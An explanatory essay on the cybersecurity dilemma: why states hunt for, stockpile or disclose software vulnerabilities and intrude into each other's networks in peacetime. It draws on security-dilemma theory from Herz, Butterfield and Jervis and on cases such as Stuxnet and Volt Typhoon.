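# The Cybersecurity Dilemma: Why States Hunt for and Stockpile Software Vulnerabilities, and What AI Changes

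## Software flaws, exploits and the security dilemma

The cybersecurity dilemma is a problem in international relations. A state that wants only to be safe may still search for secret flaws in software, keep the ones it finds, and use them to enter other states' networks. Those states then have reason to feel less safe, and to do the same. Ben Buchanan, the scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft who named the dilemma, argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that two nations that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

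Understanding the cybersecurity dilemma takes some technical knowledge of how a mistake in a program becomes a way into a network and how that way in is closed. It also takes some knowledge of the security dilemma, a theory older than the internet about why states that want peace arm against each other. AI matters to both, because AI systems can now do much of the searching for flaws that used to require scarce human experts.

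### The life of one flaw

A hypothetical program called Courier moves files between offices. It runs on 100,000 machines in hospitals, banks and government departments on several continents, including the foreign ministries of two rival states. Courier should release a file only to someone who has typed the right password, but because of a programmer's mistake, it skips the check when a request arrives in an unusual form.

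This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Most programming mistakes, such as a misspelled menu, don't allow this. The flaw in Courier stays in the code for four years without anyone noticing it.

Then an analyst at one rival's intelligence agency finds the flaw. The agency employs people to search for unknown flaws, which is called vulnerability hunting. The flaw is a zero-day because Courier's maker still doesn't know about it and so has had zero days to fix it.

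The analyst knows that the program sometimes skips a check, but cannot yet do much with that discovery without an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause an effect. A colleague has to build one that works on several versions of Courier and on machines with different settings, without crashing them, which would draw attention. People use "zero-day" for both exploits of this sort and the flaws they rely on. This can be confusing, because a routine update that changes nearby code can break the exploit without fixing the flaw.

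The agency can now tell Courier's maker about the flaw, which is called disclosure, or keep it secret and unrepaired for possible later use, which is called stockpiling. In this example it keeps the flaw, and over the following year uses the exploit against a handful of targets abroad. Each use carries some risk, because a defender who studies the traces may work out how the intruder got in. However careful the agency is, someone else may also find the flaw, since it is in every copy of Courier. Independently finding a vulnerability that someone else already holds in secret is called rediscovery. A criminal group may have found the flaw last month, and the agency has no sure way to know.

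In the second year, a university researcher finds the flaw and reports it. Courier's maker confirms the mistake, writes a patch (corrected code that replaces the faulty part), tests it and publishes it with a short notice. From that day the flaw is an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known and usually has a patch, but attackers can still exploit it wherever the patch hasn't been installed. The *n* stands for the number of days since the flaw became public.

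Publishing the patch puts some owners of Courier in more danger for a while. Anyone can now compare the repaired program with the old one and work out what the mistake was, so people who could never have found the flaw themselves can build an exploit and use it on machines that are not yet patched. Installation is slow because each machine has to be updated separately. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 machines update themselves within a week. A hospital waits for months, because the supplier of its scanners must first confirm that they work with the new version. A power plant waits for its annual shutdown. Other machines go unpatched because nobody remembers that they run Courier. A year after the patch, 5,000 machines are still vulnerable, and the agency's old exploit still works on them.

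### Intrusions and their purposes

An exploit gets an intruder past a barrier, which is only one step in a network intrusion. The intruder first learns what the target runs and who works there, then gets in with an exploit or a simpler method, such as a stolen password. Once inside, the intruder establishes a foothold, or a way to return, and extends the access from the first machine to more important ones. The intruder then carries out the purpose of the intrusion. A patch closes the original way in, but it does not remove an intruder who is already inside and has arranged another way back.

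Intrusions have different purposes. In espionage, the intruder copies information and leaves the system working. In sabotage, the intruder makes the system fail or damages equipment that the system controls. The best-known case is the Stuxnet program, which disrupted Iranian centrifuges and is mentioned in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6*, a set of reviews of Buchanan's book (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018). In pre-positioning, which falls between the two, a state gains and keeps access to a rival's systems in peacetime so that it could disrupt them later.

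Espionage and sabotage begin with the same access. Suppose an electricity company's engineers discover that a foreign intruder has copied some network diagrams and left a way to return. A spy who wants to know how the grid works would leave those traces, and so would a saboteur waiting for a war. Nye and colleagues note that software for espionage can easily be used for attack, and that it is often hard to distinguish scouting an opponent from preparing the battlefield. The engineers can establish what the intruder did, but they can't infer from that what the intruder's government means to do next, so the government that has to respond must guess.

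### Herz, Butterfield and the problem of fear

Governments had to make guesses of this kind long before they had computers. The political scientist John Herz named the resulting problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He starts from anarchy, which in this field means that there is no authority above the parties, not that there is disorder. Groups that live side by side in anarchy must worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate them. To escape the power of the others, they acquire more power themselves. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Since nobody in such a world can ever feel entirely secure, the groups keep accumulating power, and this can start even if none of them wants to conquer the others.

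The British historian Herbert Butterfield came to a similar view in the same year by considering how people write about wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, first given as a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians who look back much later often find that each party was half in the right and that "a terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield thought the parties' ordinary greed and wilfulness were enough to produce situations that nobody could manage.

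Herz and Butterfield explain the fear differently, as Booth and Wheeler (2008) point out in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*. Herz attributes it to the structure of a world in which groups must "kill or perish", and Butterfield to a failure of imagination, in which each side knows that its own intentions are peaceful but cannot appreciate the fear it causes in the other. On Butterfield's account, better knowledge of the other side's intentions ought to help, though he doubted that states would ever acquire it. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of the same generation, would have expected little from such knowledge. QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) contrasts Butterfield with Morgenthau, who held that discord is inherent in the nature of things and that people follow their interests and emotions even when their knowledge suggests another course.

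Booth and Wheeler give two reasons why states struggle to know each other's intentions. First, weapons are ambiguous, because a state that also has offensive weapons can use its defenses to support an attack. Russian and Chinese planners have seen American missile defenses as cover for a first strike, since the defenses would need to stop only the few missiles that survived it. Second, no government can fully know what another government's leaders are thinking, and those leaders usually keep secrets and sometimes deceive. Even perfect knowledge of their intentions would not be enough, because leaders cannot bind their successors. A state that is peaceful today may have other aims in ten years, and will still have the weapons.

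### Jervis's two variables

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by Robert Jervis, is the basis for most later work on the subject. It defines the dilemma as a situation in which many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. People in private life can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

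Leaders who do not see this mechanism make it worse. Jervis quotes the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that founded NATO, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a nation planning aggression had any cause to fear the alliance. This reasoning is dangerously circular, because leaders who assume their arms threaten no innocent party will take any objection as proof of guilt and a reason to arm further.

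The pressure also depends on what a state stands to lose by trusting wrongly. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent calmly because it was surrounded by sea and had time to react once an enemy had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbors on every side and would have been too late if it had waited for an aggressor to become obvious. So Austria claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs, and Britain rejected the idea. Jervis argues that they disagreed because Austria, unlike Britain, could not protect itself without threatening or harming others.

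These differences led him to ask when one state's gain in security must be another's loss. His answer rests on two variables.

One is the offense-defense balance. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis divides this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. This ratio determines whether an arms race settles down or escalates. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense, and that each side treats the other's new forces as a possible threat. If a rival adds $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the rival responds with $25 million, and the increases shrink toward zero, for a total of $200 million. If it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar,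 the same first step leads to increases of $150 million, then $225 million, and spending keeps growing. The second question is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. This matters most in crises, because if the first strike decides the war, even a government that dreads war has a reason not to wait.

The other variable is whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Diplomats argued about this for years at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction empty, since a weapon looked offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that practical people could recognize clear cases even without a fine line between the two. Jervis sides mostly with Simon. Fortifications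 can shelter an attacking army but cannot occupy anyone's land. Russia made invasion harder in both directions by building its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors'. By contrast, weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are, he writes, "almost always offensive".

He gives more weight to the second. A defensive advantage only softens the dilemma, while a visible difference between offensive and defensive postures "comes close to abolishing it". Peaceful states can then recognize one another, get warning when a neighbor starts to buy offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons. But he adds that if attack is much cheaper than defense, even a peaceful state may decide that it cannot afford a purely defensive posture and buy offensive weapons, although it knows they will frighten others.

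### The four worlds

Combining the variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning | Doubly stable |

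In the doubly dangerous world, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reasons to use them early. Jervis thinks no real case fits completely, but that Europe before 1914 came close. Governments believed that attack had a great advantage, saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations, and raced to mobilize once war seemed likely.

When offensive and defensive postures look alike but defense is stronger, a state still cannot infer its neighbor's intentions from the kind of arms the neighbor buys. But it can respond slowly and with restraint, because each increase in one side's strength adds more to that side's safety than it takes from the other's. Jervis places most of military history in this category. Fortresses and natural obstacles usually made attack harder than defense, but states backed their fortresses with armies and mobile guns that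 could also be used to attack a neighbor.

He had to invent an example that combines distinguishable postures with an offensive advantage. Two nuclear powers keep all their missiles on submarines, and both have become very good at hunting submarines. Only the hunting forces threaten the other side's deterrent, because the missiles are poor weapons against submarines. A state could therefore show goodwill by not building hunting forces. But a state that knows it would never exploit such an advantage may assume that its rival knows this too, build the forces for extra safety, and start a spiral.

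Europe before 1914 is an example of both the doubly dangerous world and the doubly stable one. Trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if governments had understood this, France and even Germany could have secured their frontiers without menacing anyone. Instead, Bismarck's quick, easy victories had led them to believe that attack was easy. Which world a state is in therefore depends partly on what it believes, and a state that wrongly thinks attack is easy will behave much as if it were.

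### Aggression, deterrence and arms races

The security dilemma concerns states that would be content with what they have, and many conflicts have other causes. A government that arms to take its neighbor's land is an aggressor, so the neighbor is right to be afraid and reassurance would not have helped. Charles Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that the two cases call for different policies, since the standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, but the same firmness may increase the fear that drives an insecure one.

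Booth and Wheeler divide the decision into a dilemma of interpretation, about whether the other side is arming to protect itself or to change things by force, and a dilemma of response, about whether to signal deterrence or reassurance. Once leaders conclude that the other side is a definite threat, they face what Booth and Wheeler call a strategic challenge. If that conclusion is mistaken, and both sides end up less safe though neither wanted this, the result is a "security paradox". Booth and Wheeler complain that many writers treat this outcome and the dilemma that led to it as the same thing, and Jervis's definition, which is based on effects, does cover both. The distinction is still a useful reminder that leaders can see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. British governments in the 1930s understood needless spirals, thought that one had caused the First World War, and treated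 Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

Deterrence is a policy of trying to prevent an attack by threatening a response that would leave the attacker worse off. It can ease or worsen a security dilemma. Nobody can defend a city against a large nuclear attack, but Jervis argues that mutual deterrence has much the same effect as a strong defense, because both sides can be secure at once if each has forces that would survive a first strike. The dilemma returns when one side acquires weapons that could destroy the other's retaliatory force, even if it wants them only as a precaution.

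In an arms race, two states build up arms against each other. Fear on both sides can cause this, as can plans on both sides to attack, and the buildup alone does not show the cause. A rough test for a security dilemma is whether both states would stop if each could be certain that the other would, since states that want conquest would keep building. Arms races are not always mistakes, because, as Glaser finds in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, a buildup is in some environments a state's best available way to achieve security, even if it might provoke a war.

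### The puzzle of the open flaw

Courier looks like an easy case for this theory. A patch is as purely defensive as anything in Jervis's article, since it keeps intruders out and cannot be used to break into a foreign ministry. An exploit for a secret flaw depends largely on surprise, because owners cannot install a patch that does not yet exist, and Jervis classed weapons of surprise as almost always offensive. A state that wanted only safety should apparently disclose the flaws it finds and have them repaired.

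Unlike a fortress, a patch also makes the rival safer, because the rival's foreign ministry runs Courier too and receives the same repair. This is the reverse of a security dilemma. Jervis had described why a state might welcome a safer rival. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival has less cause to act out of fear.

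Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, described the choice for software in *America's Dilemma* (2008). Soldiers, companies and criminals all use the same operating systems and applications. A military that discovers a flaw can alert the manufacturer, which protects friends and enemies alike, or keep quiet, which leaves both exposed. The US National Security Agency has called this decision the "equities issue". Schneier thought the military should obviously alert the manufacturer, because the good uses of common software vastly outweigh the bad ones. By his account, however, the agency had gone back to hoarding vulnerabilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An aggressor has clear reasons to hoard, but it is harder to see why a state that wants only its own safety would leave open a known flaw in a program that its own hospitals run.

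## Why states enter each other's networks in peacetime

A secret flaw in Courier is worth keeping only to a state that wants to get into other people's networks. An aggressor obviously wants that. Buchanan's case that a purely defensive state does too has four steps:

1. A state that wants the option of a serious cyberattack has to gain access to the target long before it would attack.
2. A state that wants only to defend its own networks also gains by intruding into its adversary's.
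3. A state that finds an intruder in an important network cannot tell which purpose the intrusion serves.
4. It therefore assumes the worst and responds, and the response may threaten the first state in turn.

Buchanan combines the last two steps and calls the resulting three "pillars". He adds that the danger is greater because governments know little about each other's capabilities and have no agreed status quo, meaning no shared idea of which intrusions are normal. There is strong evidence that states intrude early. Evidence about how victims respond is much weaker, and most of Buchanan's critics focus on that evidence.

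### Preparing an attack from the inside

A state can design, build and test a missile on its own territory, but Buchanan explains that for a cyberattack with a precise effect, it usually has to enter the target system beforehand, study it and tailor the code to it, sometimes refining the code on a replica. The tailored code isn't easy to reuse against another target. The Pentagon calls this advance work operational preparation of the environment. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which Buchanan wrote with the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, quotes a 2010 Defense Department definition that covers both searching for a system's weaknesses and taking steps to secure access for "anticipated hostilities".

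Stuxnet fits this description. The security firm Kaspersky found evidence that spying code had preceded the attack code on Iranian targets, and the finished code was so closely tailored to Iran's centrifuges that it could not have attacked North Korea's. The hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 had also prepared for a long time, and a detailed review of that attack rated their reconnaissance above their tools and expertise. Iranian hackers needed no such preparation to overload American banks' systems with traffic in 2012, but they did little damage. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that a state that waits for a crisis to start preparing is almost certainly too late.

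Nitro Zeus was an American plan for cyberattacks on Iran in case negotiations over its nuclear program failed. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (2017), a review of Buchanan's book by the Oxford international relations scholar Lucas Kello, describes the preparations. Early in the Obama administration, American hackers searched widely for zero-days in Iran's strategic infrastructure. They targeted the Fordo nuclear facility and also penetrated financial, transportation and air defense systems. The United States never carried out the plan. Public knowledge of it rests on press reports, so its details are less certain than those of Stuxnet, whose code outside researchers could examine. But if the reports are right, the United States sought zero-days and early access to Iranian networks even while it hoped for a diplomatic settlement.

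Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of cybersecurity expertise at Cornell, accepts that intrusions take long preparation. But in the set of reviews by Nye and colleagues, she disputes Buchanan's claim that a hidden intruder can wait indefinitely before acting. Staying in contact with code on a system that has no internet connection is hard, and the longer an intruder waits, the greater the chance of discovery or of an update that breaks the exploit. If Slayton is right, a state cannot break in once and count on still having access ten years later. It has to keep breaking in, which requires a continuing supply of flaws and gives the victim more chances to notice. An intruder who expects to lose access soon also has some reason to use it early in a crisis.

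### Intruding in order to defend

A less obvious reason to enter an adversary's networks is defense. A government that knows which tools an adversary's hackers use, and whom they plan to attack next, can protect those targets in advance. Buchanan gives an example from the documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013. The NSA got into the computers from which Chinese operators launched their intrusions, and found data on past victims, future targets, the operators themselves and their tools.

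Such knowledge is valuable because intruders get much of their advantage from secrecy. An agency that found a copy of the Courier exploit on a rival's computer could look for traces of it at home, even while Courier's maker didn't know about the flaw. This knowledge is also hard to get without breaking in. Kello points out that a state can count an enemy's troops from a distance by satellite, but can assess its hacking capabilities only from deep inside its networks.

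Slayton disagrees about the motive, arguing that states intrude much more to gain security in general, and economic, political and military advantages, than to protect their own networks. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's centrifuges to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, not to improve their own cybersecurity, and the operation was an alternative to an open bombing raid. China's industrial espionage serves its economy and sometimes its military.

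Fear of an Iranian bomb is a security motive, so Stuxnet can still belong to a security dilemma, though a broader one than the word "cybersecurity" suggests. But fear can't explain the theft of commercial designs, and reassurance would not stop it. Slayton's point therefore limits how much of the world's hacking Buchanan's dilemma covers. The NSA's operation against the Chinese hackers is good evidence that states sometimes break into networks for defense, but one example can't show what share of intrusions are defensive.

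### Reading an intruder's purpose

A victim has a few clues to an intruder's purpose. Buchanan and Cunningham mention small test attacks, or a sudden increase in communication between the intruder and the code planted in the system. The target may also be a clue, since the systems that control industrial machinery are more likely to attract someone preparing an attack than someone gathering intelligence. None of these clues is reliable. Communication may also increase during routine spying, and an attack may come without it. An intruder can also change purpose without leaving any new trace, so even an accurate judgment may be out of date within a month. Some evidence suggests the first Ukrainian blackout grew out of an operation that began as espionage.

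A victim may not know who the intruder is, either. In 1998, during a period of high tension between the United States and Iraq, someone broke into the American military's computers, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to hinder American deployments. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. The culprits turned out to be three teenagers and, in one of Buchanan's accounts, a twenty-year-old, all of whom had done it for fun.

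Kello thinks this case exposes a weakness in Buchanan's book, which concentrates on states. People outside government can interfere with the signals that states send each other in a crisis and make it harder to identify an attacker. He thinks paying them more attention would have strengthened Buchanan's thesis, because they make the cybersecurity dilemma worse than the traditional security dilemma.

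Nina Kollars, a scholar of military technology, suggests that the same fact may have nearly the opposite effect. Skilled hackers move in and out of government service, and a state may direct an attack, encourage it or merely benefit from it. A government that can't tell which happened may decide not to retaliate. If it faces enough intrusions from all sorts of people, it may become reluctant to use force over any of them. Solar Sunrise gives both views some support. American officials wrongly suspected Iraq, but they did not strike it over the intrusion.

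In his response, Buchanan welcomes research on non-state actors but doubts that they can match states. The United States, for example, has secret relationships with telecommunications companies, and China used its national internet filter to attack the software site GitHub in 2015. He is more impressed by private researchers, who have publicly identified operations that probably cost tens of millions of dollars. No comparable industry existed to unmask spies during the Cold War. Such exposure matters for the dilemma because an intrusion frightens its victims only once they learn of it.

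### What frightened governments do

Moonlight Maze was a series of Russian intrusions into unclassified American networks in the late 1990s. The Russians were only collecting intelligence, but the intrusions were so extensive that they alarmed Washington. As Buchanan recounts in Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017), the senior national security official Richard Clarke called the intrusions pre-war reconnaissance, and Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war.

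Officials do sometimes assume the worst about an intrusion, but they don't always respond by threatening the intruder. When a journalist asked Ash Carter, Obama's last secretary of defense, what some Russian intruders in the Pentagon's networks had wanted, Carter said in effect that he didn't know, but that the priority was to get them out as quickly as possible. Throwing out an intruder is a response to fear that threatens nobody. The dilemma continues only if the victim does something that makes the intruder less safe, such as breaking into the intruder's networks or preparing its own attack.

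Jon Lindsay, then a political scientist at the University of Toronto, found this part of the argument the least convincing in his review of the book. He cited wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider ran with American civilian policymakers and military personnel. Players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they considered them too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. Lindsay argued that states choose hacking when they want to avoid escalation, because it lets them compete below the level at which the other side would retaliate with force. Most victims of serious operations have done nothing, imposed sanctions or answered covertly.

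Lindsay also argues that fear can produce concessions, because a government that discovers a deep intrusion may learn that it would lose a war, and settle. During the Cold War, American and Soviet intelligence services constantly probed each other, and so each side learned what the other cared about. On this view, states may have to tolerate a great deal of hacking to avoid something worse. Intruders also have a practical reason for restraint, according to Lindsay. One who tries to cause damage and fails will probably reveal the exploit and lose access, whereas one who keeps quiet can go on collecting intelligence.

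Schneider's games, as Lindsay describes them, are evidence about whether players would launch cyber operations. Buchanan is concerned with a different decision, how leaders react when they find that someone has already entered their networks. The players did believe that cyber operations are provocative, which gives his argument some support.

In his reply, Buchanan agrees that, as of 2018, no state had answered a cyberattack with a military strike, and that the vast majority of operations stay below the threshold of war. But he thinks governments have often understood espionage in military terms, as in Moonlight Maze, and he fears they will be less restrained if they discover an intrusion during an existing crisis. New leaders can also perceive intrusions differently from their predecessors.

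Two years later, Buchanan and Cunningham distinguished four ways such a discovery might play out between great powers. In inadvertent escalation, leaders find the intrusion so threatening that they use force. In deliberate escalation, they use force for other political and strategic reasons, without which they would have ignored the intruder. Leaders may also dismiss the threat as bluster, or take it seriously but hold back because war would not be worth it. Only inadvertent escalation shows the full mechanism that Buchanan fears, and it would be hard to tell apart from deliberate escalation afterwards, since leaders who wanted to fight for other reasons could use the intrusion to justify it.

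They report that studies using historical data, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. They still conclude that the risk of escalation can't be dismissed. The United States and China had not had a military crisis since both began building offensive capabilities in the mid-2000s, and the research relied heavily on American participants. Chinese military writers recognized that attack and preparation are hard to distinguish, but did not discuss how this might lead to escalation. These are fair reasons for caution about the reassuring studies, but inadvertent escalation remains a possibility with no confirmed case.

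More recently, Emily Harding and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, designed three wargames to see how American policymakers would respond to a large cyberattack that killed people at home. Harding (2025) reports that the games exposed dangerous confusion. But the players did not face the harder choice of how to treat an intruder who has done nothing yet, because the attacker's purpose was already clear.

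Slayton also argues that some of the fear comes from domestic interests. When officials say that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, they are often asking for more money and authority for offensive operations. The rapid growth of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, suggests that they have had some success. Security companies also profit from fear of intrusions, because they sell protection against them. These interests could raise tension between two states even if neither had done anything new. Slayton also doubts that cyberspace favors attackers in general, a question her work on costs examines more closely. Citing the political scientist Erik Gartzke, she adds that even where attackers do have the advantage, it might make war less likely, because invading armies are generally thought to need their command networks more than defending armies do.

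Buchanan replies that he, like Slayton, would assess the offense-defense balance for particular pairs of adversaries. But he thinks the dilemma depends more on what policymakers believe about the balance than on the facts, as it did before 1914, and many believe that offense has the advantage. He defends the companies' evidence on the grounds that competitors often reach the same conclusions about an intrusion and many researchers have no profit motive. This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer Slayton, because if budgets and marketing produce much of the fear, reassurance from a rival will do less to reduce it.

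### Unknown arsenals and no agreed normal

Cold War governments could usually find out roughly what weapons the other side had, even when they doubted its intentions. States know much less about each other's hacking capabilities, which depend on secrecy. Buchanan thinks the most dangerous position is when a government knows that its rival has been building capabilities but not how powerful they are or where they are aimed. Kello notes that some states, including Britain, have admitted to having offensive capabilities. Rivals learn from such admissions that there is a threat, but not how large it is.

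Without an accepted status quo, a state finds it harder to judge any single intrusion it discovers. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually came to roughly agree on what nuclear weapons and missile defenses meant, so each could recognize a departure from that understanding. States have no such understanding about intrusions into a power grid. In *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* (2025), the former White House official Anne Neuberger urged Washington to make clear that pre-positioning in certain infrastructure crosses a red line. When the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) was still calling for them to begin getting Chinese hackers out of American infrastructure.

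### Volt Typhoon

The intrusions that prompted these appeals are the best public test of Buchanan's argument. The United States and its allies attribute the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group began gaining access to infrastructure organizations on the American mainland and Guam, a US territory in the Pacific, in mid-2021. In May 2023, Microsoft judged with "medium confidence" that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

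In February 2024, the NSA said that the intruders had in some cases stayed inside networks for years to position themselves for attacks on operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes such as water treatment. Their victims included communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. The Australian government's cybersecurity center, ASD's ACSC (2024), reported that some footholds were at least five years old, which would put the first of them well before 2021. Once inside, the intruders mostly used valid accounts and legitimate tools already on the victims' machines. This technique, called living off the land, makes an intruder hard to distinguish from an employee.

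Early in 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its traffic. The group then relied more heavily on another method, which it had used since late 2023. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes this method, citing Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen. The hackers linked hijacked home-office routers and other equipment into short-lived chains, which they could replace in less than two minutes. They used the chains to exploit further flaws, including zero-days in several products that companies use to manage their networks. Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims, including defense contractors, water and energy organizations, and emergency services. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following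 US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the operation also affected Energy Department facilities.

Chinese officials used to blame a criminal group for intrusions into American ports, water utilities and airports. But at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, they linked the years of intrusions to growing US support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to Cyber Daily's account of the same report, but the Americans present thought the meaning was clear.

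China still publicly rejects American accusations of this kind and now makes a similar one. In August 2026 the United States seized internet domains that it said another group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against critical infrastructure. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement lacked evidence. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that Lin also accused the NSA of breaking into China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and pre-positioning there to disrupt it. China's Ministry of State Security said in October 2025 that it had solid evidence of that intrusion. Lin said Washington had never responded.

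Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that a state needs early access to a network to have the option of attacking it later. The case also suggests that victims can sometimes infer an intruder's purpose. American agencies reached a judgment about the purpose of this campaign, probably helped by the choice of targets, since a water utility has few secrets worth years of effort. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts the case with Salt Typhoon, another Chinese campaign, which it groups with the major espionage breaches of the past decade.

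American officials can tell preparation for an attack from spying, but they still face the older problem of telling whether the preparation is a deterrent or part of a plan to attack. China could use the access to delay American forces while it invaded Taiwan. It could also hold the access as a threat, to discourage the United States from intervening in a conflict that China would prefer not to start. The Geneva remarks sound more like a deterrent, but China would also benefit from giving such a warning if it planned to invade.

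The United States has so far responded with evictions, public warnings, court-authorized seizures and operations against the hackers' networks. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi recommend going further by giving priority to offensive operations against Chinese campaigns, alongside better defenses. If Washington follows this advice, Beijing will find more American intruders in its networks, and each government will have better evidence for its accusations against the other.

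That would look like a spiral, but fear may not be its main cause. Access to the networks of American ports would help China in a war over Taiwan whether or not the United States was inside Chinese networks, so Beijing might well continue even if Washington stopped. Beijing may see defending its claim to Taiwan as a matter of security, while Washington may see the same claim as a wish to change things by force, and the intrusions don't show which view is right.

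### Cyber persistence theory

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett explain peacetime intrusions without assuming that states misread each other's fear. In their cyber persistence theory, states are always in contact because their networks are connected and always contain flaws. A state can therefore gain something every day by exploiting others' weaknesses, and it must expect others to exploit its own. A state that holds back leaves the initiative to its adversaries. In this view, constant intrusion is the normal condition of cyberspace.

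The theory is close to American policy. The Defense Department's 2018 strategy adopted "defend forward", which means acting against hackers in foreign networks before they reach American ones. Cyber Command calls its version "persistent engagement". Goldman led the team that wrote the command's vision statement that year, so she knows the policy from the inside and has a stake in its success.

Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2025), in *Setting the Stage*, extend the theory to preparation for war, which they call contingency campaigning. Their main example is Volt Typhoon, in which China compromised infrastructure that American forces need to mobilize, improving its chances in a conflict over Taiwan. They consider this reasoning "unassailable" from Beijing's point of view. They want the United States to do the same, for instance by making Chinese commanders doubt their plans and their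 control systems. They expect hacking to achieve little as a threat. In January 2022, Russia damaged the systems of dozens of Ukrainian government bodies and told Ukrainians to expect worse, but this had no visible effect on Ukraine's position.

The disagreement with Buchanan over why states intrude matters in practice because it affects whether restraint could work. If states intrude out of fear, one that stays out of its rival's power grid, and can somehow prove it, might persuade the rival to do the same. But if they intrude because opportunities keep arising, the rival will take advantage of that restraint.

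Fischerkeller and colleagues also overstate the agreement in research on escalation when they assert that it has reached the single conclusion that campaigning during competition does not raise the risk of war, apart from operations against nuclear weapons systems. Buchanan and Cunningham reviewed much of the same research and would not dismiss the danger. The assertion also covers only periods of competition, whereas contingency campaigning prepares for crises, when Buchanan expects a discovered intrusion to do the most harm. Decades of quiet competition are only weak evidence about the effects of discovery in a crisis.

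Persistence theorists, Buchanan's rivals, could accept nearly all of what he says about the everyday uses of hacking. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a discussion of a powerful new AI model, he said that cyber operations are better at shaping a situation than at sending signals. He compared them to stealing a card or stacking the deck, rather than changing how the other side plays its hand.

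### Telling fear from opportunity

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis distinguish between negative and positive feedback in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). A system with negative feedback tends to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. With positive feedback, movement in one direction leads to more movement in the same direction. A security dilemma is a case of positive feedback. If intrusions follow a security dilemma, a state that discovers a rival in its networks should intrude more than it otherwise would have, and the rival should respond in kind. If persistence theory is right, intrusions should depend mainly on opportunities, such as newly found flaws and valuable targets, and a discovery should have little effect on how often the victim intrudes elsewhere. Supporters of defend forward hope for negative feedback, in which pressure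 on hackers reduces their activity.

Ferren and colleagues find that US offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity, and that efforts at deterrence have not changed its behavior. Volt Typhoon recovered quickly after 2024 despite the American campaign against it. Its recovery fits both the idea that states will keep intruding whatever happens and Buchanan's account, in which pressure gives a frightened rival another reason to continue. It is hard to reconcile with the expectation that pressure would soon make a frightened rival stop.

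A better test would examine what states do after they discover an intrusion. China says it found the NSA in its time service, and the United States found Volt Typhoon in its utilities. If fear matters, each government should then have expanded its intrusions against the other beyond its earlier trend, and more than it did against countries it had not caught. The response to verified restraint would be stronger evidence. If one side proved it had withdrawn from the other's civilian infrastructure, a matching withdrawal would support Buchanan, and a rush to exploit the opening would support the persistence theorists. Internal documents could also show whether officials approved operations because they feared a rival's access or because they saw a chance to gain. States conceal all three kinds of evidence, though leaks and archives sometimes reveal internal documents.

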